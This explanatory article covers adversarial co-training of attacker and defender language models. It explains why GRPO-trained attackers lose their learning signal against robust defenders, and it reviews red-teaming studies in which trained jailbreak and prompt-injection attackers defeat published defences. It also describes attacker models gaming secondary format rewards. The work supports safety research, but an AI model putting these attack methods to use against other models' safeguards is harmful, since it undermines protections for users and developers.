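# Vanishing attacker reward once the defender language model becomes robust

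## Training an attacker and a defender against each other

Adversarial co-training is a method for making language models harder to misuse. Developers train an attacker model to write inputs that make a defender model fail, and they train the defender to withstand them. Each model trains against the other's current version, so the attacks should get harder as the defences get better. After every attempt, a judge (a program, a classifier or another language model) scores whether the attack succeeded, and both models learn from the scores.

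Training an attacker and a defender against each other can stall once the defender gets good at refusing. Suppose the attacker is given one goal, such as getting help with a burglary, and makes eight attempts. If the defender refuses all eight, each attempt scores zero, even if one came close to working and another was hopeless. A training algorithm that learns by comparing scores can't learn anything from these attempts. If this happens on nearly every goal, the attacker stops improving. The defender will then have an excellent record, whether it is robust or still has weaknesses that this attacker will never reach.

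### Why developers train attackers

Most of this work concerns two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content a model reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its own attacker, also counts a direct form of injection, in which the user types instructions into the chat to override the developer's. Indirect injections are placed in a web page, an email or a file that the model opens while working. They can succeed even when the model completes its task. In an example from *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an agent completes the purchase its user asked for but leaks a one-time passcode along the way.

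Writing such attacks by hand is expensive, which limits their number and variety. Wallace and colleagues argue that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a fixed collection of attacks and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

Prompting an ordinary model to write attacks takes less compute than training an attacker, but it is less effective. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a prompted language model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After the attacker was trained with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, the figure passed 40% in the most aggressive setting. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that uncensored models, whose safety training has been removed, do not automatically perform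 well as attackers; they need training against a defender's particular weaknesses.

A trained attacker also steadily supplies new training data. OpenAI uses GPT-Red directly in training its production models. Companies outside the AI industry also train attackers. At the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained one against the guardrails of financial-services language models in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*.

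### One round of training

The simplest worked example is in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker and Phi-4-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, as the defender. Each round starts with 96 goals, which are harmful requests from the public benchmark AdvBench. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal, 1,536 in total, and the defender answers every one. A classifier marks each attack as a success or a failure based on the answer, and the training program updates the attacker's weights. The attacker then writes another 1,536 attacks against the same defender, and the program updates its weights again.

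The defender trains next. Each successful attack yields a pair of answers, the harmful one that the defender gave and a short refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the defender to favour the refusal. Tava also includes pairs for harmless requests, in which the helpful answer is preferred to the refusal, so that the defender does not learn to refuse everything. Each run lasted 12 such rounds.

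The attacker and defender updates here both depend on successful attacks. Tava's defender trains only if the round has produced at least four, so if the attacker finds none, neither model learns.

Other teams vary the steps. The bank's attacker tries 12 attacks for each of four goals per round, over 50 rounds, and only the attacker learns. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender as often as its budget allows, and only its final submission counts. In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker builds a whole task, including the user's request, the available tools and what the tools return. The defender attempts each task several times, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward.

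Tava uses a success-only reward, which is 1 if the judge marks the attack a success and 0 if not. This is appealing because the attacker gets no credit for anything short of the result the developers want. Against a strong defender, though, a success-only reward becomes sparse, meaning that it is zero on nearly every attempt.

Most of these papers report the attack success rate, which is easy to misread because it can be counted in several ways. Tava reports both the share of goals on which the attacker's first attack succeeds and the share on which at least one of eight attacks does. On 26 goals kept out of training, the untrained attacker in the first run scored 4% by the first count and 15% by the second. After 24 updates, it scored 73% and 100%. Wallace and colleagues use the more generous count, in which one success is enough.

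In Tava's first run, 33.5% of all training attacks succeeded. This rate counts attacks rather than goals. Tava also scored the 26 goals against the original defender, frozen before training, but scored each training attack against the defender as it was at that point in training. A fall in the training success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the attacker got worse or the defender got better.

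### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many of these systems update the attacker with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each attempt with the prediction of a second model, the critic, which is typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO does without the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same goal, and the average reward of the group serves as the yardstick. How much better an attempt scored than its group is its advantage:

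A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, which Tava sets to one millionth. The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the advantage. A clipping rule discourages large changes.

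In a group of eight attacks with two successes, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. The update makes the attacker more likely to produce the two attacks that worked and less likely to produce the six that did not.

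If only one of the eight attacks succeeded, its advantage would be 2.65, because a smaller standard deviation magnifies the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of GRPO's biases, in which advantages grow when nearly all attempts at a question succeed or nearly all fail. The bias helps an attacker facing a strong defender, because a single success gets a large advantage. If no attack succeeds, r_i − mean is zero for every attack, so every advantage is zero.

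Besides preventing division by zero, the constant ε can keep trivial differences between scores from turning into large advantages. This matters for Liu and colleagues at the bank, whose judge gives graded scores rather than just zeros and ones. They use an ε of 0.1, which would reduce the 1.73 above to 1.41.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty is a term in the training objective that grows as the model's word probabilities move further from those of a reference model, usually the model it started as. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It is high when the attacker's writing varies and near zero when the attacker produces almost the same thing every time.

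Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep their attacker from settling on a single successful attack, but stronger penalties made attacks more varied at the expense of success. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of replies were offensive, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the same word. Entropy can measure this kind of narrowing. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, with 12 categories of risk and 10 styles of attack, and compute the entropy over the cells. They call an attacker collapsed when that entropy falls below a set fraction of its maximum and a few cells dominate. Rewording an attack does not move it to another cell, so paraphrasing alone does not raise the entropy.

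### Who trains whom

Perez and colleagues trained only the attacker. They kept the chatbot fixed, used a classifier as the judge, and updated the attacker with advantage actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method. The later systems train both sides and differ mainly in how many models they use and which update they apply.

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, developed, has a single model play both roles. It learns from both sides of each exchange through REINFORCE++, a relative of PPO without a critic. (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe Self-RedTeam's update as GRPO, but its own paper specifies REINFORCE++.)

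Paulus and colleagues object to the shared weights, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models at the same time with DPO-style updates. The attacker writes two versions of an attack, the judge picks the better one, and the update shifts the attacker towards it.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the two models separate but updates them in turn with GRPO, freezing one while the other trains. Its attacker first learns from example attacks, because an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write them. AdvGRPO, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, also alternates GRPO updates between two models, after training the attacker first. GPT-Red uses reinforcement learning to train one attacker against a population of defenders that train at the same time.

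The newest systems mostly recombine these parts. DACE alternates between training the attacker and the defender, as MAGIC does. AgentSafeEvo also uses GRPO, but it updates both models from the same set of interactions, and its defender is an agent that uses tools. CoER goes back to PPO, with a separate critic for each model, and trains each model against current and past versions of its opponent.

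### Opposed rewards

In the simplest design, whatever one model gains the other loses. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a judge to score, from 0 to 1, how fully the defender's response meets the harmful goal. The attacker receives that score, and the defender receives 1 minus the score.

If the game used only harmful goals, the defender could win by refusing every request. Developers prevent this by mixing in harmless requests and rewarding the defender for answering them. In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the attacker also rewrites the harmless requests to look dangerous, and it earns reward when the defender refuses one.

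Paulus and colleagues think exactly opposed rewards make it too easy for the attacker to win. If an attack reduces the defender to gibberish, the defender has neither helped nor properly declined, so the attacker wins without exposing anything of interest. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for causing a specific mistake, either help with a harmful request or refusal of a harmless one. CoER departs from exact opposition for a different reason. It penalises the defender for staying safe without finishing the task, but doesn't reward the attacker for that outcome. The defender gets 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for staying safe but not finishing, and −1 if the attack succeeds. The attacker gets 1 for a success and 0.05 for a failed attack in the correct format.

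Exactly opposed rewards do allow a safety guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that if Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, then the defender responds safely to any prompt, by the judge's standard. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so at equilibrium it must average at least zero. If some prompt drew responses that averaged below zero, the attacker could do better by switching to it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

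Wen and colleagues consider this guarantee too weak because it ensures safety only on average. They adopt a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best response to each possible prompt. That gives a stronger guarantee in theory, but the defender trains only on the prompts that the attacker writes.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Their proof also relies on the attacker switching to a winning prompt whenever one exists. An attacker that has stopped learning will not switch, and its repeated failures look the same in the training scores as the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

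## How the attacker's learning signal disappears

GRPO can learn only from informative groups, meaning groups of attempts whose rewards differ. With a success-only reward, a group is informative only if at least one attack on the goal succeeds and at least one fails. As the defender improves, informative groups become rare well before the attacker's success rate reaches zero. Changes in the attacker then depend on any other terms in the training objective.

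### How often a group is informative

Suppose every attack on a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attacker makes G attempts. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group is informative, so the chance of an informative group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives this rate for language models that train on mathematics problems. An attacker facing a strong defender almost never succeeds in all G attempts, so the formula approximately equals the chance of at least one success.

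| Success probability p | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

With eight attempts per goal, more than half of the groups are still informative after the success probability p has fallen from 50% to 10%. Below 10%, the share of informative groups shrinks almost in proportion to p.

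Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained a prompt-injection attacker called RL-Hammer. Each training step used eight goals, with a group of eight attempts at each. If one attack in 1,000 succeeded, an informative group would appear about once every 16 steps. Training makes 40 passes through 310 goals, for a total of 12,400 groups and 99,200 attacks. At the same success rate, about 99 of those groups would be informative.

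Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table. When p is small, a group of 64 attempts is about eight times as likely to be informative as a group of eight, but it also uses eight times as many attempts. For a fixed total number of attempts, the expected number of informative groups therefore barely changes with group size.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards uninformative groups and generates new ones until the batch is full. At one success in 1,000, it would need to generate about 125 groups of eight to find one it could keep. Each of those 1,000 attacks needs an answer from the defender and a score from the judge. If p is exactly zero for a goal, no amount of sampling helps. Koyluoglu (2026) points out in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that choosing goals more cleverly doesn't help with that goal either, because selection can only move attempts to goals that already give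 a signal.

Uninformative groups are also common in ordinary reinforcement learning. Bay and Yearick used the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be uninformative. Koyluoglu gave a small Qwen model eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems and found that it succeeded either every time or never on 51.4% of them.

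Uninformative groups are less worrying in mathematics, where many come from problems the model has already mastered and mainly waste computing time. A stalled attacker's uninformative groups come from goals it has not yet learned to achieve, but GRPO assigns zero advantage in both cases. The difficulty of a mathematics problem also stays fixed, and developers can start with easy ones. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) observes that difficulty in prompt injection depends mostly on the target model and its defences. In co-training, it also rises as the defender learns.

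### What a lone success is worth

A lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), because it is 1 − 1/G above the group's mean and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. The advantage therefore rises from 2.65 with eight attempts to 3.87 with 16, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. (Koyluoglu uses the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger, so a lone success there gets (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47 with eight attempts.)

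A large advantage for one attack doesn't mean a large update for the group. Bay and Yearick prove that, at the first step after sampling, a group with k successes produces an update equal to

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

A "direction" here is the change in the weights that would make an attempt more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For eight attempts, it is 0.5 when four succeed, 0.33 when one succeeds, and zero when none does. Its square, the reward variance, has an expected value close to p(1 − p) in a large group. This peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

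A lone success therefore still produces two-thirds of the largest possible update, if the difference in directions is the same. But it seldom happens. Averaged over all groups of eight, including the uninformative ones, the first factor falls nearly 180-fold, from 0.46 at a success probability of 50% to 0.0026 at 0.1%.

Early training can depend heavily on groups with a single success. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reanalyzed the three runs of the earlier co-training study to measure these groups' share of the total positive advantage. Over the first three updates, the share was 47%, 66% and 45% in the three runs. Over the last three updates, when success was common, it was between 2% and 8%.

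Recorded successes are also less reliable when real ones are rare. Suppose one attack in 1,000 works, and the judge marks one in 500 failed attacks as a success. About two-thirds of the recorded successes are then mistakes, and GRPO rewards each as strongly as a real one.

### Comparing the formula with a training run

The three runs in Tava's first study allow a rough check of the formula. Over the first three updates, the training attacks had a median success rate of 4.2%. With 16 attempts per goal, the formula predicts that about 50% of groups will be informative, and Tava reports 39%. Over the last three updates, the median success rate was 40.1%, for which the formula predicts more than 99.9%, and Tava reports 89%.

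Goals differ in difficulty, so fewer groups are informative than if every goal had the average success rate, because the formula's curve bends downwards everywhere. If the attacker never succeeded on half the goals and succeeded 8.4% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 4.2%, but only 38% of groups would be informative. That is close to Tava's result, though it doesn't show that the goals divided this way. A closer check isn't possible because the formula needs the success rate of each goal, and the published figures are medians.

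The signal grew in these runs because the attacker improved faster than the defender. In each round the attacker could take up to 128 optimizer steps over two updates, while the defender took about 12. Tava notes in the follow-up study that the results don't show what more extensive defender training would do.

Tava had set rules in advance for a weakening signal. The training program skips an attacker update if fewer than 64 attacks have a nonzero advantage. Every attack in an informative group has a nonzero advantage, so an update needs at least four informative groups out of 96. The rule prevents the program from fitting the attacker to a few examples, but it would also discard the last few successes of an attacker that was about to stall.

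A run stops completely in any of these cases:

- More than 20% of attacks are invalid in each of the last three attempted updates.
- The attacker once broke the original defender on at least half of the development goals, given eight attacks per goal, but has managed 10% or less at each of the last four checkpoints.
- The program has skipped the last six updates for lack of a learning signal.

No run met any of these conditions, and the program never skipped an update. Even the least successful batch of 1,536 attacks contained 40 successes.

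### Plain GRPO against defended models

Wen and colleagues saw the learning signal fail when they began developing RL-Hammer with unmodified GRPO. Their attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, received a reward of 1 if the target carried out the injected action with the correct details and 0 otherwise. It succeeded about 60% of the time against a Llama model of the same size without an injection defence, but its success rate was near zero against commercial-scale models and models with built-in defences, even after extensive training.

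The researchers identified sparse reward as the main reason the attacker failed to learn. When they trained it against a robust model alone, its reward stayed close to zero throughout. The robust models still had weaknesses, which the researchers later exploited by training the attacker against an easy and a robust target together.

Yin and colleagues ran plain GRPO as a baseline for their own method, and their results vary more. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, the attacker's single attempts succeeded 5% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks, slightly less than the 7% for a combination of hand-written templates. Against GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI also trained to resist injections, plain GRPO reached 46% on a benchmark of tool-using agents, where the hand-written attacks reached at most 3%.

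A defence therefore doesn't always stop a plain attacker from learning, because a low rate of early success is sometimes enough to get it started. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, trained plain reinforcement learning attackers against 16 models and tested their 100 best strategies on harmful requests kept out of training. The strategies succeeded 0.50% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, hardly more than the 0.45% for the unaltered requests. They succeeded 44.85% of the time against Gemma 2 9B, even though the unaltered requests succeeded only 1.55% of the time.

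AUTO-RT trained its attackers with PPO, so the problem isn't limited to GRPO. If every reward is zero, PPO's critic learns to predict zero, and the advantages shrink towards zero.

Some methods compare each attempt with a fixed constant rather than the group average, as Bay and Yearick mention, so even a group of eight failures produces an update. With a success-only reward, though, that update could only make all eight attacks less likely. It would contain no information about which came closest to succeeding.

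### How secondary rewards take over

Developers often reward an attacker for more than success. They may also want attacks that follow a certain format, stay faithful to the goal, or differ from earlier ones. They usually give these extra rewards a small weight so that success remains the main aim, but GRPO's normalisation can undo this weighting when every attack fails.

Write the total reward of attack i as r_i = s_i + w·f_i, where s_i is the success reward, f_i is a secondary reward and w is its weight. If s_i is zero for the whole group, only w·f_i is left. Both its distance from the group mean and its standard deviation are proportional to w, so w drops out of the division:

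A_i = (f_i − mean of f) / (standard deviation of f)

Suppose eight attacks all fail, but four have the correct format and earn a bonus of 0.01. The mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the well-formatted attacks get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. Four real successes out of eight would produce the same advantages. A bonus of 0.0001 would give nearly the same advantages with a typical ε of one millionth.

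In a group with one success, the 0.01 format bonus has little effect, changing an attack's advantage by only about 0.03. When every attack in the group fails, the bonus alone determines the update. At a success rate of one in 1,000, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight.

This takeover is an inference from the formula, but other work supports parts of it. *GDPO* (2026) shows that a pair of attempts with rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same normalised advantages as a pair with rewards of 0 and 2, so the size of the difference is lost. *MO-GRPO* (2025) finds that when GRPO sums several rewards, its advantages favour whichever reward varies most. As the defender becomes robust, the variance of a success reward tends to zero, so almost any other reward will eventually vary more.

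RL-Hammer's results with a format bonus fit this account. The attacker has to enclose its injection in special markers, because without that requirement it sometimes wrote extremely long or endless prompts. Wen and colleagues tried giving a separate reward for using the markers, but even when this bonus had a small weight, the attacker quickly learned to satisfy the format and neglected the attack. In the final design, the attacker gets the reward only if the attack succeeds and the format is correct.

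Liu and colleagues describe a similar drift in AUTO-RT. Their attacker has to write varied strategies and keep each attack consistent with the original harmful request. As the target gets safer, almost every response counts as safe, so the safety score gives the attacker little guidance. The attacker then focuses more on meeting the two constraints and less on finding weaknesses. AUTO-RT uses PPO, so this can happen without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Once the main reward stops varying, only secondary rewards that still vary can guide training. With GRPO, lowering the weight of the secondary reward may not prevent this.

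A larger ε would reduce the influence of small bonuses. With ε = 0.1, the value the Commonwealth Bank team used, the 0.01 bonus above would produce advantages of about ±0.05 rather than ±1. This ε also shrinks the advantages from real successes, but much less.

*GDPO* normalises each reward separately before combining them. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it in AdvGRPO so that no single reward dominates. It protects the success reward as long as that reward varies within the group. If all attacks on a goal get the same success reward, the advantage from that reward is zero, but the advantages from the secondary rewards stay at full size. AdvGRPO then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch. If the success advantage were zero throughout the batch and only one secondary reward remained, this rescaling would cancel that reward's weight again.

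Bullwinkel and colleagues see a benefit in secondary rewards, which keep working when success is rare. One of their rewards scores whether the attacker's prompt is coherent, faithful to the goal and consistent with the chosen strategy. A reward like this may lead the attacker towards its first successes, but a reward for using the right markers probably won't. The normalisation treats both kinds of reward the same way, so developers have to choose a secondary reward that is worth optimising on its own.

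The KL penalty can still change the attacker when the rewards provide no learning signal. In the standard GRPO objective, the penalty applies to every attempt, including those with zero advantage. During a long run of failures, it keeps pulling the attacker back towards its starting model, with no success reward to oppose it. Tava's program avoids this by leaving uninformative groups out of the update.

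### How a few lucky successes end exploration

An attacker can also stall after some success. Yin and colleagues describe how this happens when almost every attack fails. GRPO has only a few successful attacks to learn from, so it reinforces their particular wording and structure. The attacker's entropy falls, its attempts become more alike, and it is less likely to find a different attack that works. The next update again has only the familiar successes to reinforce, so entropy falls further. In this entropy collapse, the attacker's output becomes so uniform that it no longer tries new things.

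The large advantage of a single success makes this more likely, because it doesn't reflect whether the attack reveals a general weakness or worked only on that goal.

Informative groups become even rarer once the attacker repeats itself. Tava's defender, for example, always chooses its most likely next word, so in principle it gives identical attacks identical answers. If the attacker writes the same attack 16 times, either all 16 succeed or all 16 fail. The success probability for each goal moves towards zero or one, where no group is informative. To get a learning signal again, the attacker would have to write different attacks, which it has stopped doing.

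Yin and colleagues plot a run of plain GRPO against Meta-SecAlign-8B in which the average reward stays near zero while entropy collapses. To counter this, they reward entropy when it gets too low and give rare successes extra weight.

Yin and colleagues find that the KL penalty is not enough to prevent the collapse, even though it includes a term that favours high entropy. Wen and colleagues removed the penalty from RL-Hammer because even a coefficient of 0.01 left the attacker with noticeably lower rewards. Holding the attacker close to its starting point can prevent the specialisation that training is meant to produce.

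Yin and colleagues also argue that failed attacks dominate the update and dilute the few successes. This is harder to reconcile with the formula, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. In a group with seven failures and one success, the failures together carry only as much weight as the success. The failures may still make learning less efficient, since pushing the attacker away from seven failed attacks doesn't show it which attacks might work better.

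Attacks can also become less varied when success is common. In Tava's follow-up, attacks kept becoming more alike after a large share of them succeeded and lone successes no longer contributed much to the updates. Entropy collapse can therefore begin while the attacker still succeeds often. The damage becomes visible if the defender later learns to block the one approach the attacker still uses.

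### Why the defender's signal fades too

When attacker and defender both start from untrained models, the defender tends to win. Bullwinkel and colleagues found this with AdvGRPO, and their explanation is that deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. A defender can already refuse, and it can answer many different attacks with the same refusal. An attacker has to find particular wording that gets past the refusal, and early on it has few examples to learn from.

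Each improvement in the defender removes some of the attacker's informative groups, so the attacker learns more slowly and the defender's task becomes even easier. This is why AdvGRPO trains the attacker first.

The defender can stop learning too, even with an early lead. AdvGRPO's rewards are exactly opposed on harmful goals, so a group that is uninformative for one model is uninformative for the other. If all eight attacks in a group fail completely, the attacker gets eight zeros and the defender gets eight ones. The defender then has no worse answer to compare with, so it learns nothing about safety from that group.

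Only the harmless requests in the batch can then change the defender's behavior, so the helpfulness reward drives its training, much as secondary rewards drive the attacker's. If this training made the defender too willing to help, nothing in its reward would counteract the change until an attack succeeded again. The attacker might find the new weakness and restart the contest if it was still exploring, but it might miss the weakness if its output had collapsed.

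Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, had a similar problem. A GAN trains a generator to produce realistic data, such as images, and a discriminator to tell generated data from real data. In the original formulation, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the probability that the discriminator gives to a generated image being real. When the discriminator confidently rejects every generated image, D is close to zero, the loss is almost flat and the generator gets very little gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested maximising log D instead, which gives a strong gradient even then. This works because D still differs slightly between images and the generator can compute how to raise it. The same fix doesn't help an attacker whose judge returns zero for every attack, because the scores have no differences to amplify.

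## Weaknesses that a stalled attacker leaves hidden

An attacker's success rate can be close to zero for three main reasons. The defender may be robust, so that few working attacks exist. The attacker may have stopped learning before it found the attacks that work. Or the attacker may have learned well at first, then settled on a few methods and kept using them after the defender learned to block them. More than one of these can be true of the same run. A developer who can't tell them apart doesn't know whether the defender is ready for use.

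### Why the training curve is not enough

Both models change during co-training, so the training curve shows only the gap between them. When the curve is near zero, it looks equally flat under all three explanations.

The attacker's earlier success rate helps only a little in explaining why its reward vanished. If the attacker never succeeded, it may never have started learning, or the defender may have been very strong from the start. If success rose and then fell, the defender may have become robust, or it may have learned to block only the few methods the attacker used most. Bullwinkel and colleagues save their AdvGRPO defender when the attack reward levels off, because they reason that neither model improves after that and that further training only risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. On this account, a plateau marks the end of useful training, whether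 or not the defender still has weaknesses.

Logging the attacker's entropy alongside its reward can reveal a collapse, but normal entropy doesn't rule one out. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a method that adjusts each update to keep entropy steady. Entropy stayed up, but the attacker used much the same framing for nearly every request and changed only the phrasing.

### One defender, two very different results

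Yin and colleagues provide the clearest case because they kept the defender fixed. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, an attacker trained with plain GRPO succeeded on 5% of single attempts, while one trained with their method, PISmith, succeeded on 87%, averaged over the same 13 benchmarks. Both attackers started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on the same 100 examples.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
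|---|---|---|
| Hand-written templates | 7% | not reported |
| Best search method | 21% | not reported |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

A developer who saw only the plain GRPO result would have concluded that the defence stops 19 out of 20 attacks, even when the attacker has trained against that model. Training an attacker also appeared to gain nothing over using templates, which would have seemed to confirm that the defence was strong. Both conclusions would have been wrong, and the developer would have deployed a defender with weaknesses that a better-trained attacker of the same size could exploit on nearly every try.

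A second trained attacker would not always have corrected the mistake. On HotpotQA-Long, a benchmark of questions about long documents, plain GRPO never succeeded, even with ten attempts per goal. RL-Hammer succeeded on 4% of the goals with ten attempts, which would have seemed to confirm that the defender was robust, but PISmith succeeded on 99%.

Even PISmith's 87% understates the weakness. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on 300 examples from three benchmarks instead of 100 from one, its single attempts succeeded 99% of the time. GPT-5-nano, an OpenAI model with its own protections against injection, looked much safer at first. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle email, banking and travel, single attempts against it succeeded 24% of the time, but this rose to 52% after the attacker trained on a wider set of tasks.

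These experiments show how large the error can be when an attacker stalls, but not how often attackers stall in co-training, because the targets were fixed.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Published defences have often looked safe because the attacks against them were weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which used either fixed collections of attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computation, and their success rate was above 90% against most of them.

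They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo with a search attack, in which a language model keeps revising its best attempts using feedback from the target. The table compares this attack with a single fixed template. The protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model (here the 70-billion-parameter version).

| Defence | Approach | Fixed template | Search attack |
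|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | trains the model on attacks | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | filters inputs | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | filters inputs | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | filters inputs | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | filters inputs | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% |

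Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. PIGuard was the most resistant defense, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

The other four defences faced an attacker trained with GRPO. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised safety prompt. It succeeded 100% of the time against both Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ, which trains the model to ignore instructions hidden in data. Data Sentinel checks whether an input stops a second model from repeating a secret key, and its developers had reported almost no missed attacks. The attacker got past it every time and made the protected model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

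The run against Data Sentinel began much like a stall, with the attacker's early attempts all failing and earning uniformly low scores. Midway through training, the attacker found a handful of attempts that partly worked, quickly improved them, and ended with a reliable attack. If the team had stopped while scores were still low, it would have recorded another near-zero result for the defence. It probably helped that the attacker received graded scores rather than just success or failure, could revise each attack over five rounds, and had the method section of the paper describing the defence.

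Most of the original low attack success rates didn't come from stalled attackers, so this study can't be used to estimate how common stalling is. It also changed the attack method, the budget and the attacker's knowledge together, and separated out the effect of knowledge only for MELON. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. An attacker could therefore exploit most of the weakness by searching harder, without knowing about the defence.

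### How a weakness survives co-training

A weakness that the attacker never finds produces no training example for the defender. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the defender's training set to contain only successful attacks.

Suppose a defender has two unrelated weaknesses and the attacker finds one of them. The defender trains on the successful attacks and fixes that weakness. Every attack now fails, so the attacker gets no reward that could lead it to the other weakness, the defender gets no example of it, and more training changes nothing. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a "shallow equilibrium" in which the defender looks safer than it is.

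AdvGRPO's defender shows that training against one kind of attack can also protect against others, though unevenly. Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained this defender, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against a 14-billion-parameter attacker. They then tested it on four public collections of harmful prompts, including DAN, which contains jailbreaks that people had shared online, and WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests in many ways.

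| Test set | Before co-training | After co-training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

A developer who tested only on HarmBench would have expected about one harmful answer in 20, but the rate on the DAN prompts was about one in four. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks "may explain" the weak result on DAN. They are right to be cautious, because they didn't train a second defender against a more varied attacker with everything else unchanged.

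Other causes could explain these results. Attack success fell by the same proportion on WildJailbreak and HarmBench, but stayed higher on WildJailbreak because it started much higher. The reduction was clearly smaller only on DAN, where replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the larger one made little difference, lowering the rate from 25.7% to 24.0%. A narrow attacker doesn't always leave this weakness. MAGIC's attacker also used a fairly narrow range of strategies, but in a separate evaluation its defender, built on the same Qwen model, cut success on DAN from 32.7% to 4.3%.

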